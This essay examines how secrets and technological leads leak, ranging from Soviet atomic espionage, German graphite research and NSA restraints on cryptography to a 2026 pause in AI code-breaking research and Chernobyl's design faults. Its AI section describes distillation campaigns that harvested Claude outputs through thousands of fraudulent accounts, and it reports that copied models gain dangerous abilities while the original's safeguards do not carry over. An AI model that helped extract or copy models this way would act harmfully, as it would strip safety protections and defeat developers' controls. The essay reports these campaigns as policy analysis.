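Rivals who rediscover a secret have to redo the work. A leak saves them part of that work, and occasionally nearly all of it. Theft is the obvious route, but rivals have also learned from what a secret's holders stopped publishing, from proof that a goal could be reached, and from published papers that nobody in their country of origin had recognized as useful.

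### What the atomic spies were worth

The physicist Klaus Fuchs went to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists and gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb he was helping to design. People still disagree about how much time he and the other spies saved the Soviet Union. A reviewer of Nancy Greenspan's biography *Atomic Spy*, writing for the CIA, called the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the "direct result" of infiltration.

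Georgy Flerov, a Soviet nuclear physicist, thought the spies had saved one or two years at most. In an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), he said Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves.

History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb project six months to two years. It also describes a quarrel in the 1990s, when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it had left them many questions to answer. Both groups had reputations to defend, though the scientists produced documents to support their account. In 1946, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet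 Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet test came in 1949, which is consistent with a fairly modest saving.

The American lead was four years and one month, measured from the first American nuclear test to the first Soviet one. If spying saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, the lead would otherwise have lasted between four years seven months and six years one month, so spying shortened it by between a ninth and a third. Most of the lead remained even though the spies passed on information from inside the design team, because the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to make plutonium.

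### What rivals learn without stealing

The wartime patent orders seem to have kept new technology out of print until 1945, but a sudden lack of publications can itself reveal secret work. Flerov was serving as an air force lieutenant at the front in 1941 and 1942 and tried to follow uranium research in his spare time. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign publications had stopped carrying articles on the subject and concluded that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, describes a two-year gap in published work from Britain, America and Germany. Flerov wrote to leading scientists and officials, and eventually to Stalin, urging a Soviet programme.

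Breit's committee, which began holding back fission papers in June 1940, caused much of the American part of that silence. Some physicists had already started withholding papers on their own. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Louis Turner of Princeton sent Leo Szilard a paper in May 1940 predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that could undergo fission. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to ask the journal to delay publication. Flerov could tell from the missing papers that a secret existed, but he could not learn about plutonium from them. Hiding the research was probably worth alerting him, although it is hard to say what his letters changed, since Soviet spies in Britain were already reporting on the work there.

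Proof that something is possible can help a rival even when the details are wrong. A chain reaction needs each fission to release enough neutrons to cause at least one more fission. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson warned the British government, and two groups of German scientists wrote separately to ministries in Berlin. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

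Szilard had asked the French to hold such results back. They refused for several reasons. One was that an American news service had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the same discovery, so the French thought the request had come too late. OpenAI similarly helped its rivals when it hinted publicly at how o1 worked.

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published a method for calculating how waves scatter from objects with edges. Earlier methods ignored the effect of edges on the electric currents that a radar wave produces on a surface. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains that Ufimtsev added the extra currents that edges cause. Engineers at Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret American aircraft laboratory, used his theory to design stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the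 Secret of Stealth* reports that Ben Rich, the laboratory's former director, wrote that the idea lay deep inside a long, dense Russian paper.

Rich may have embellished the story for his memoir, and Lockheed still had to turn the equations into an aircraft that could fly. But no ordinary review before publication would have caught this paper, because the reviewer would have had to foresee a use that apparently occurred to nobody in the Soviet Union. To prevent all such losses, a government would have to classify most of physics.

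### Did the graphite secret matter?

The usual example of a secret that sent a rival the wrong way is Enrico Fermi's graphite measurement, which American physicists withheld in 1940. Weart thought publishing it might conceivably have kept Germany working on graphite and changed the course of the war. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany couldn't have built a practical graphite reactor anyway.

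Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, a unit of area, and a lower figure is better for a reactor. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson obtained 3.0 for pure carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, obtained about 7.5. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so Bothe's result left almost no margin.

The modern value is about 3.2. Park and colleagues think Fermi came close to it largely because errors cancelled out. American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942 and got 4.9. Both countries also used the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their results wrong by about 20 percent.

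The larger problem for Germany was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, compared with 1.4 in the best American graphite. The Americans owed most of this advantage to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and they then obtained the highest wartime priority for processing it. Germany lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and needed its remaining coke for steel.

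The Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that impurities, not carbon itself, were to blame. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron in April 1941, only three months after Bothe's experiment. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. An earlier warning might have started the search for better material sooner, but it would not have supplied the coke needed to make it.

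Park and colleagues make the stronger case, so graphite is a weaker example of secrecy redirecting research than it first appears. German secrecy may also have done some of the damage. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. The American silence also hurt allies. Weart notes that British scientists, too, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

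### How AI secrets escape

An AI company has several things to protect, and they escape in different ways.

| What escapes | Main routes | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Break-ins, or copying by an insider | Enough chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Staff moves, conversation, published hints | Engineers, data and chips to make the idea work |
| Model behaviour | Training another model on the outputs | A strong model of its own, and a new supply of outputs after each release |

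Losing a model's weights would be worse than losing a bomb design, because a thief who copies the weights has the finished model and needs nothing like a plutonium industry to use it. But the weights of a leading model fill a very large file, so a company can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its computers and watching for unusual transfers. Sharing weights with approved outsiders is also risky. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

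An algorithmic insight is much harder to guard because an employee can leave with it in their head. California, where several of the leading American companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies to employees who leave, but it is hard to prove that they used a remembered idea rather than general experience. Leaks through conversation leave even less evidence, so estimates of how often they happen are largely guesswork.

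The best figures on leaks concern model behaviour, which can leak through distillation, where developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they can also distil a competitor's. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

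Anthropic reported larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and 23 million to Moonshot. It counted another 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Much of this activity was meant to capture the models' reasoning. Anthropic also reported that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over.

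In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of their strategy. They said that it shortens development considerably, and that DeepSeek used it to train R1, which followed o1 by four months. Their evidence about R1 is muddled, because most of the American models they list for DeepSeek came out after R1 appeared in January 2025. Those models may have contributed to later versions of R1, but they came out too late to be used in training the original.

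Chinese commentators have disputed the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, but Tian's argument is about whether distillation is legitimate and doesn't address the account records.

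Restricting access to a model prevents distillation while the restriction lasts. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use. The three US agencies reported that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale. Yet within four months, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building one kind of attack. Its maker, Zhipu, had distilled hacking skills from leading American models, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The four-month gap therefore reflects both leakage and Zhipu's own research, in unknown proportions.

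In July 2026, Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* predicted that the United States would fail to stop the practice. By October, Anthropic had early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. But a 90 percent cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February count had taken. Anthropic's experiments also produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, so the benefit to a rival probably falls by much less than the volume of data.

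### A simple model of lead time

A secret's holder loses a lead when somebody else finds the result or when it leaks. Suppose that rediscovery happens at a steady rate of r times a year and leakage at a rate of k, and that neither affects the other. In any short period the chance of losing the lead is then (r + k) multiplied by the length of the period. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each period gives the chance of still being alone after t years:

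exp(−(r + k)t)

The average lead is 1/(r + k) years. The table works through two cases. The rates are illustrative and do not come from data.

| | Slow field | Fast field |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery rate, r | 0.25 a year | 2 a year |
| Leakage rate, k | 0.15 a year | 1 a year |
| Average lead | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| Chance of still being alone after one year | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of still being alone after two years | 45% | 0.2% |
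| Average lead if nothing leaked | 4 years | 6 months |

The last row matters most for deciding how much to spend on security. Preventing every leak would add 18 months to the average lead in the slow field but only two months in the fast one, even though the fast field leaks far more. The gain is smaller in the fast field because outsiders would soon find the answer anyway.

One way real leads differ from the model is that leakage and rediscovery are not independent, because a hint helps outsiders search. If news that a method works doubled the rediscovery rate in the slow field, the average remaining lead would fall from 30 months to about 18, even without any theft.

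The rates also differ between secrets and change over time. Suppose that half of a company's secrets belong to the slow field and half to the fast one, and that the company cannot tell which are which. Then 36 percent of the secrets would last a year, twice the 18 percent the company would expect from the average combined rate of 1.7 a year. About 93 percent of the survivors would be slow-field secrets, so a secret that has already lasted a year is likely to last longer from then on than a new one. The leak rate can also rise over time, for example when a company releases a model and anyone who can buy access can start copying its behaviour.

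Finally, the model measures how long only the holder knows the secret, which may be much shorter than the holder's practical advantage. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb before the first one had exploded, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its own. Someone who stole an AI model's weights might be able to use them almost immediately.

### Can leakage be estimated per person?

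Counting the people who know a secret might give a value for k. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built such a model to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. He estimated its parameters from scandals that did become public. His lowest estimate gave each person about a four-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret in a given year.

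The later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* gives a formula for the leakage rate. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a year, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at four in a million, a secret kept by 5,000 people would leak at a rate of about 0.02 a year, so it would last 50 years on average. Reaching the slow field's rate of 0.15 would take about 40,000 people.

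Those figures greatly understate the risk that research secrets will leak. Los Alamos employed only thousands of people, yet Soviet spies were working there within two years of its opening. Grimes estimated how often people tell the public about wrongdoing, but a spy secretly tells one foreign government, and an engineer who changes jobs may not think of sharing what they know as leaking. Rivals also seek out the people who know most and offer them money, a cause or a better job, so some people are more likely to leak than others, and leaks aren't independent.

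Relying on exposed scandals biases the estimate the other way, because it leaves out conspiracies that nobody ever exposed. The formula also has a mathematical flaw. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as a rate, and because a chance can't exceed one, the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year, however many people know the secret. If people leaked independently, the rate would be about N times p, with no upper limit. The difference is negligible for a few thousand people, but for a million the formula gives 63 percent when the correct figure is 98 percent.

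Limiting how many people know a secret should still reduce leakage. But a company with 500 trusted staff isn't necessarily ten times safer than one with 5,000, since a rival may need to recruit only one person from either.

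## Can a government restrain research done outside its own laboratories?

A company or agency can choose which of its own people to trust with a secret, but it has far less power over a professor or competitor who works out the same thing independently and never agreed to keep it secret. The NSA has tried to restrain such outsiders in two periods. Between 1977 and 2000, it delayed some academic cryptography by weeks or months and prevented very little of it, though controls on exported products lasted much longer. In autumn 2026, according to press reports, it halted code-breaking research at leading AI companies with only a private request.

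### Letters, grants and secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that published much of the new work on cryptography. US arms-export regulations covered encryption equipment and technical data about it, and Meyer warned that publishing such data without government approval might be illegal. According to Bellovin's lecture slides, *The Crypto Wars*, Meyer wrote the letter on his own time. A Senate committee that investigated in 1978 found no sign that the agency had told him to write it.

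The letter had an effect anyway. Martin Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer advised that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped mailing copies of their paper to the thousands of readers who had asked for one, and resumed in December. The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the export rules to stop Americans from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

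Hellman had tried to avoid this kind of conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should stay away from, but they would not tell him. An agency can't expect outsiders to avoid areas it won't name, but naming them would have shown foreign governments where to look.

The NSA also wanted the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, to stop funding cryptography. The foundation refused, but in 1980 it told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman didn't want the NSA's money because he could not tell what conditions might come with it, and the foundation eventually gave him the grant.

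Patent law gave the NSA a more formal power. In April 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler for ordinary radios that Carl Nicolai and a few partners had developed privately in Seattle. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the order on Davida's device ended after about six weeks. Nicolai went to the newspapers, and his order ended after about six months. Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in the same week as Meyer's letter, later blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic error.

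These two cases are unusual because publicity decided them, and few private inventors under such orders have had a university chancellor to complain on their behalf. The orders also bind only people who apply for patents, and American law let an inventor publish first and apply within a year. The inventors of RSA did this, so their method was already public when the patent office received their application in December 1977.

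Nuclear law reached further than the law on cryptography, which has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Under that act, information on how a hydrogen bomb works is "born secret". In March 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the subject by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance who had used interviews and unclassified sources. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. Even with a statute and a court order, the government had held back one article for about six months.

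### Asking for voluntary review

Inman then tried persuasion. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestrained publication could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its own messages, and invited academics to discuss it. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, but authors could refuse.

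Davida cast the only vote against the voluntary scheme. He considered any restraint unnecessary and likely to discourage research, and argued that the NSA should keep its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else. The majority could reply that a voluntary scheme was better than the law some officials wanted, and that the NSA might know of a danger a paper's author had missed. The NSA seldom asked for changes, perhaps because few papers were dangerous, or because it did not want to draw attention to the ones that were.

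The scheme could do little once an author's colleagues had seen a paper, as one dispute showed. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast ciphers for ordinary computers. Xerox showed it to the NSA and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet that July.

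By then the White House had set a more general policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify the work, and it may add other restrictions only if a statute provides for them. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research. It therefore gives universities a clear rule but offers little protection to an AI company that pays for its own work and keeps the results to itself.

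A 1987 case showed how poorly patent secrecy orders suited research done abroad. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented a way for a person to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it, and they applied for an American patent in July 1986. In January 1987, at the request of the US Army, the patent office ordered them to keep the method secret and to warn every American who had seen it. By then they had spent six months presenting it at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States. Once the press and other cryptographers heard of the order, the government rescinded it within two days. Shamir believed that the NSA had helped to get it lifted, so the agency may by then have understood the limits of such orders better than the Army did.

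### Controls on products

According to an essay from CIRSD, an international-affairs think tank, the NSA tried first to prevent publication, then to control government standards, and finally, in the 1990s, to use export controls. The stages overlapped, because the agency had already bargained over the standard cipher that the government adopted in 1977. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in *The Crypto Wars*, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise reduced the number to search by a factor of 256.

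Controls on products had more effect than controls on papers because a company that wants to sell software abroad cannot easily hide it. From 1992 the government let American companies export certain ciphers after a quick review if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Some companies made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, while others shipped only the weak one. In 2015, after those rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted "export-grade" encryption and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it.

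The export rules made less sense when the product was a description of research. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers. A few months later it refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Anyone could export a hash function, which computes a fingerprint of a file, but exporting a cipher required a licence. In 1992 the State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish his code and even his paper explaining it. He sued in February 1995, and the department soon dropped that requirement for the paper. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and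 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so no higher court has settled how far the government may restrict cryptographic code.

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, recalls another dispute from those years. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt calls while government agencies held spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw in the system, and the administration eventually abandoned it. Companies and security researchers had opposed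 the chip for other reasons too, so Blaze's discovery was only part of why it failed, but it is a clear example of an outsider finding a weakness that the designers had missed.

### The findings and the pause of 2026

The second attempt concerns AI models that can find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose because they should resist attack by future quantum computers. The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods.

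These findings are separate from the work Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. The table lists the events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the Trump administration begin private talks about the companies' progress |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research goes on hold |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill |
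| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused potential breakthroughs |
| 2 December | US agencies issue public warnings, and eight technology companies endorse them |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the pause at Google and the rules that the NSA is considering |

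On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

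The NSA is considering whether to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, according to a Reuters story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency may also seek to see significant findings first and to limit how far commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. It has shown its proposals to the companies. Reuters based its account on two unnamed people and could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

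The evidence for the pause is good but incomplete. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) describes how several news organisations reported parts of the story within a week, but they relied on anonymous sources, and the companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped at the NSA's request. Axios reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reposted on the web forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026).

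### Reasons to hold back

Replacing encryption takes years because it's built into browsers, bank systems, phones and equipment that nobody has updated for a decade. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027. For everyone else, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031. Anyone who published a practical attack before then could expose every organisation that hadn't finished replacing its encryption.

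New encryption can't protect messages that have already been recorded. The NSA warned on 2 December that foreign governments are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Only delaying an attack can help protect those messages, and it does so because most secrets lose value with age.

These arguments support withholding a method that somebody has already found, but the argument for stopping the search depends more on theft. According to the Axios article, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. The AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a company that has not yet found an attack has less to steal. However, a pause does not stop rivals from finding the attack themselves, so it gains little time if they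 are close behind.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the government's role in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue", described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". Altman has reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but his position also hinders OpenAI, since its own researchers are among those who have to stop.

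The NSA's conduct so far also counts in its favour. In this case it told the public to replace vulnerable systems, and did so sooner than the companies had expected, even though critics have long suspected that the agency would rather exploit a weakness than have it fixed.

### What the restrictions could cost

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security researcher, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, which the companies presumably kept improving, and Chinese laboratories also lose ground if they aren't working on the same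 problems, so the pause does not necessarily mean that two-thirds of the American lead has gone. But American researchers have lost nearly two months in which they could have learned how serious the weaknesses are.

Secrecy also leaves the people who must act on the warning with too little information. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that those who speak may lose access to the most important event of their careers. The public has had to rely on hints. He expects panic to lead to a hurried replacement that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems offline. Because bitcoin depends on cryptography, its price fell sharply after the warning, although the officials had said there was no immediate threat.

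A security warning can reveal clues about the secret finding behind it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA issued guidance telling operators of its most sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods. Within two days, outsiders were using the guidance to guess what the AI companies had found. Their guesses may be wrong, but foreign intelligence agencies can make the same inferences with better resources. This is hard to avoid, since a government can't tell people what to replace without drawing attention to it.

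Attempts to break encryption also help defenders, because cryptographers trust a system only after many capable people have failed to break it. Live Science's *AI found a weakness* describes how Claude Mythos Preview supplied the missing idea for an attack that substantially reduced the estimated security margin of HAWK, a candidate for future use. Finding a weakness before anyone depends on a scheme causes little disruption, while finding it afterwards can require another replacement that takes years. A rule that stopped commercial users from looking for weaknesses would have to allow this kind of work, which would be difficult if the same techniques apply to candidates and to systems already in use.

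Shafi Goldwasser, who helped found the modern theory of cryptography, accepts some restraint. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she distinguishes "caution in the disclosure of scientific discoveries" from slowing the discoveries themselves, which she opposes because she doubts that mathematical results will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. She has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, as a co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, but her view is common among academic cryptographers.

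By her distinction, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold their methods but wrong to stop their research. Their joint statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports of a pause are accurate, the companies endorsed this argument while their own research was on hold.

The value of giving the NSA a first look at results depends on what the agency does with them, though the arrangement might seem to fit what Goldwasser accepts because it concerns disclosure. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and knowing about a new weakness could help with either. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Castro points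 to a worse precedent, in which the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys so as to weaken it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed this, and NIST later withdrew the method. Researchers who remember it may be reluctant to show the agency their results first.

### Who could still do the work

The clearance proposal would change who does the research as well as what they publish. Reuters' sources said that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then deny them access to it. American AI companies, which employ specialists from many countries, would have to ask for exemptions or reserve the most important research for American staff.

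In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down a design for a device he called a laser and had a notary stamp the pages. He joined a small company, TRG, which asked the Defense Department's research agency for $300,000 to build one. In 1959 the agency offered about $1 million and classified the project. Gould had attended a Marxist study group in the 1940s, and the government refused him a clearance. His colleagues could ask him questions but could not show him their results or let him into the rooms where they worked. In May 1960 Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories, who had far less money, operated the first laser.

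Gould's exclusion may not be why TRG lost the race. Maiman used a ruby crystal, which several leading physicists had dismissed as unsuitable, while TRG concentrated mainly on metal vapours. Bell Laboratories, whose scientists faced no such restriction, also lost. The case is better evidence of how officials decide whom to clear. They judged Gould's loyalty without considering how much the project needed him. A clearance rule for AI cryptography would probably exclude more people than the laser project did, because foreign citizens generally cannot hold an American clearance, however trustworthy they are.

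The government would also need a legal basis. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. Research that a company pays for itself would not normally qualify. A company could agree to government control in a contract, but a general rule for private research would resemble the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, and Congress has never passed such a rule for cryptography. A general rule would also be open to the constitutional challenge that the courts did not finally resolve in Bernstein's case.

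### Fewer laboratories, closer rivals

The NSA has more influence over private cryptography research in 2026 than it had in 1977, although its formal powers have changed little. Anyone with the right training could do the research of the 1970s with pencil and paper, and Clifford Cocks found GCHQ's method in an evening. No agency could have watched every mathematics department. The recent findings came from unreleased models that only a few companies can build, so officials could reach most of the relevant American researchers by speaking to three companies. Those companies also have many other dealings with the administration, including its unpublished tests of their models, so they have reasons to agree to requests they could legally refuse.

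An informal pause is also harder to challenge than the old orders were. Davida and Nicolai each received a document they could show to a newspaper, and they had a legal right to appeal. The reported pause had no published terms or end date. For several weeks the public did not know it existed, and the researchers who disliked it could only complain to their employers or speak anonymously to reporters.

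The NSA has no such influence abroad. In 1987 the US government could not silence three researchers in Israel. In 2026 the most capable foreign laboratories are in China, and the US and British governments estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading ones. The American companies began private talks with the administration in the summer, so they may have had models able to find these weaknesses by the end of August 2026. If so, a similar lag would put comparable models in foreign hands between the end of December 2026 and the end of March 2027. The 90-day estimate that Reuters' source mentioned would move that date to the end of November 2026.

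These dates are rough and may be too early. The published estimates mostly compare released models, while the American findings came from unreleased ones. A foreign laboratory would also need skilled cryptographers and perhaps a great deal of computing power, which Chinese companies find harder to obtain. Even if all this doubled the longest estimate to 14 months, foreign researchers would have comparable models by the end of October 2027, more than three years before the 2031 goal for replacing vulnerable encryption.

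## What does secrecy do to safety work?

The AI companies that paused their code-breaking research at the NSA's request in 2026 had already found weaknesses that someone will have to fix, so the pause held back safety work as well as a capability. Earlier secrecy regimes also held back safety work in nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cipher design. Closed groups in those fields solved some hard safety problems, but they did much worse when they lacked reports from the technology's users or when nobody outside could make them act on what they knew.

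### Two faults in the Chernobyl reactor

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), mainly blamed the operators in a report that year. The group's later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It also reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had concluded that the designers knew of the faults before the accident.

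The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite moderator and boiling water as its coolant. The water also absorbed neutrons, so when some of it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to sustain the chain reaction. In some conditions, extra steam raised the power, which made still more steam. The original design calculations predicted that the reactor would shut itself down if it lost all its water. Calculations from 1980 onward predicted a surge about five times the size at which a chain reaction grows too fast for any mechanical control.

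The other fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing section arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

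The danger depended on how much absorbing material the operators had left in the core. Calculations made after the accident showed that a shutdown strongly reduced the reaction from the start with the equivalent of about 30 rods in place, but added to it for the first eight seconds with only seven. The rules set a minimum of 15, but the operators thought its purpose was to help them keep the power even across the core. They also could not easily check the current figure, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each result.

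### A decade of warnings

Soviet specialists had several chances to correct these faults, as Shteynberg's commission described.

| Date | What specialists learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | A reactor at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMKs, had an accident and released radioactivity | Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel |
| May 1976 | A ministry commission recognised the danger from steam, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, wanted a faster shutdown system | Engineers installed one only after the 1986 accident |
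| 1980 | The design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including too few rods in the core | Designers used the study for later reactors but did not warn operators of the danger |
| November–December 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor revealed the rod fault | The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, which he never made |
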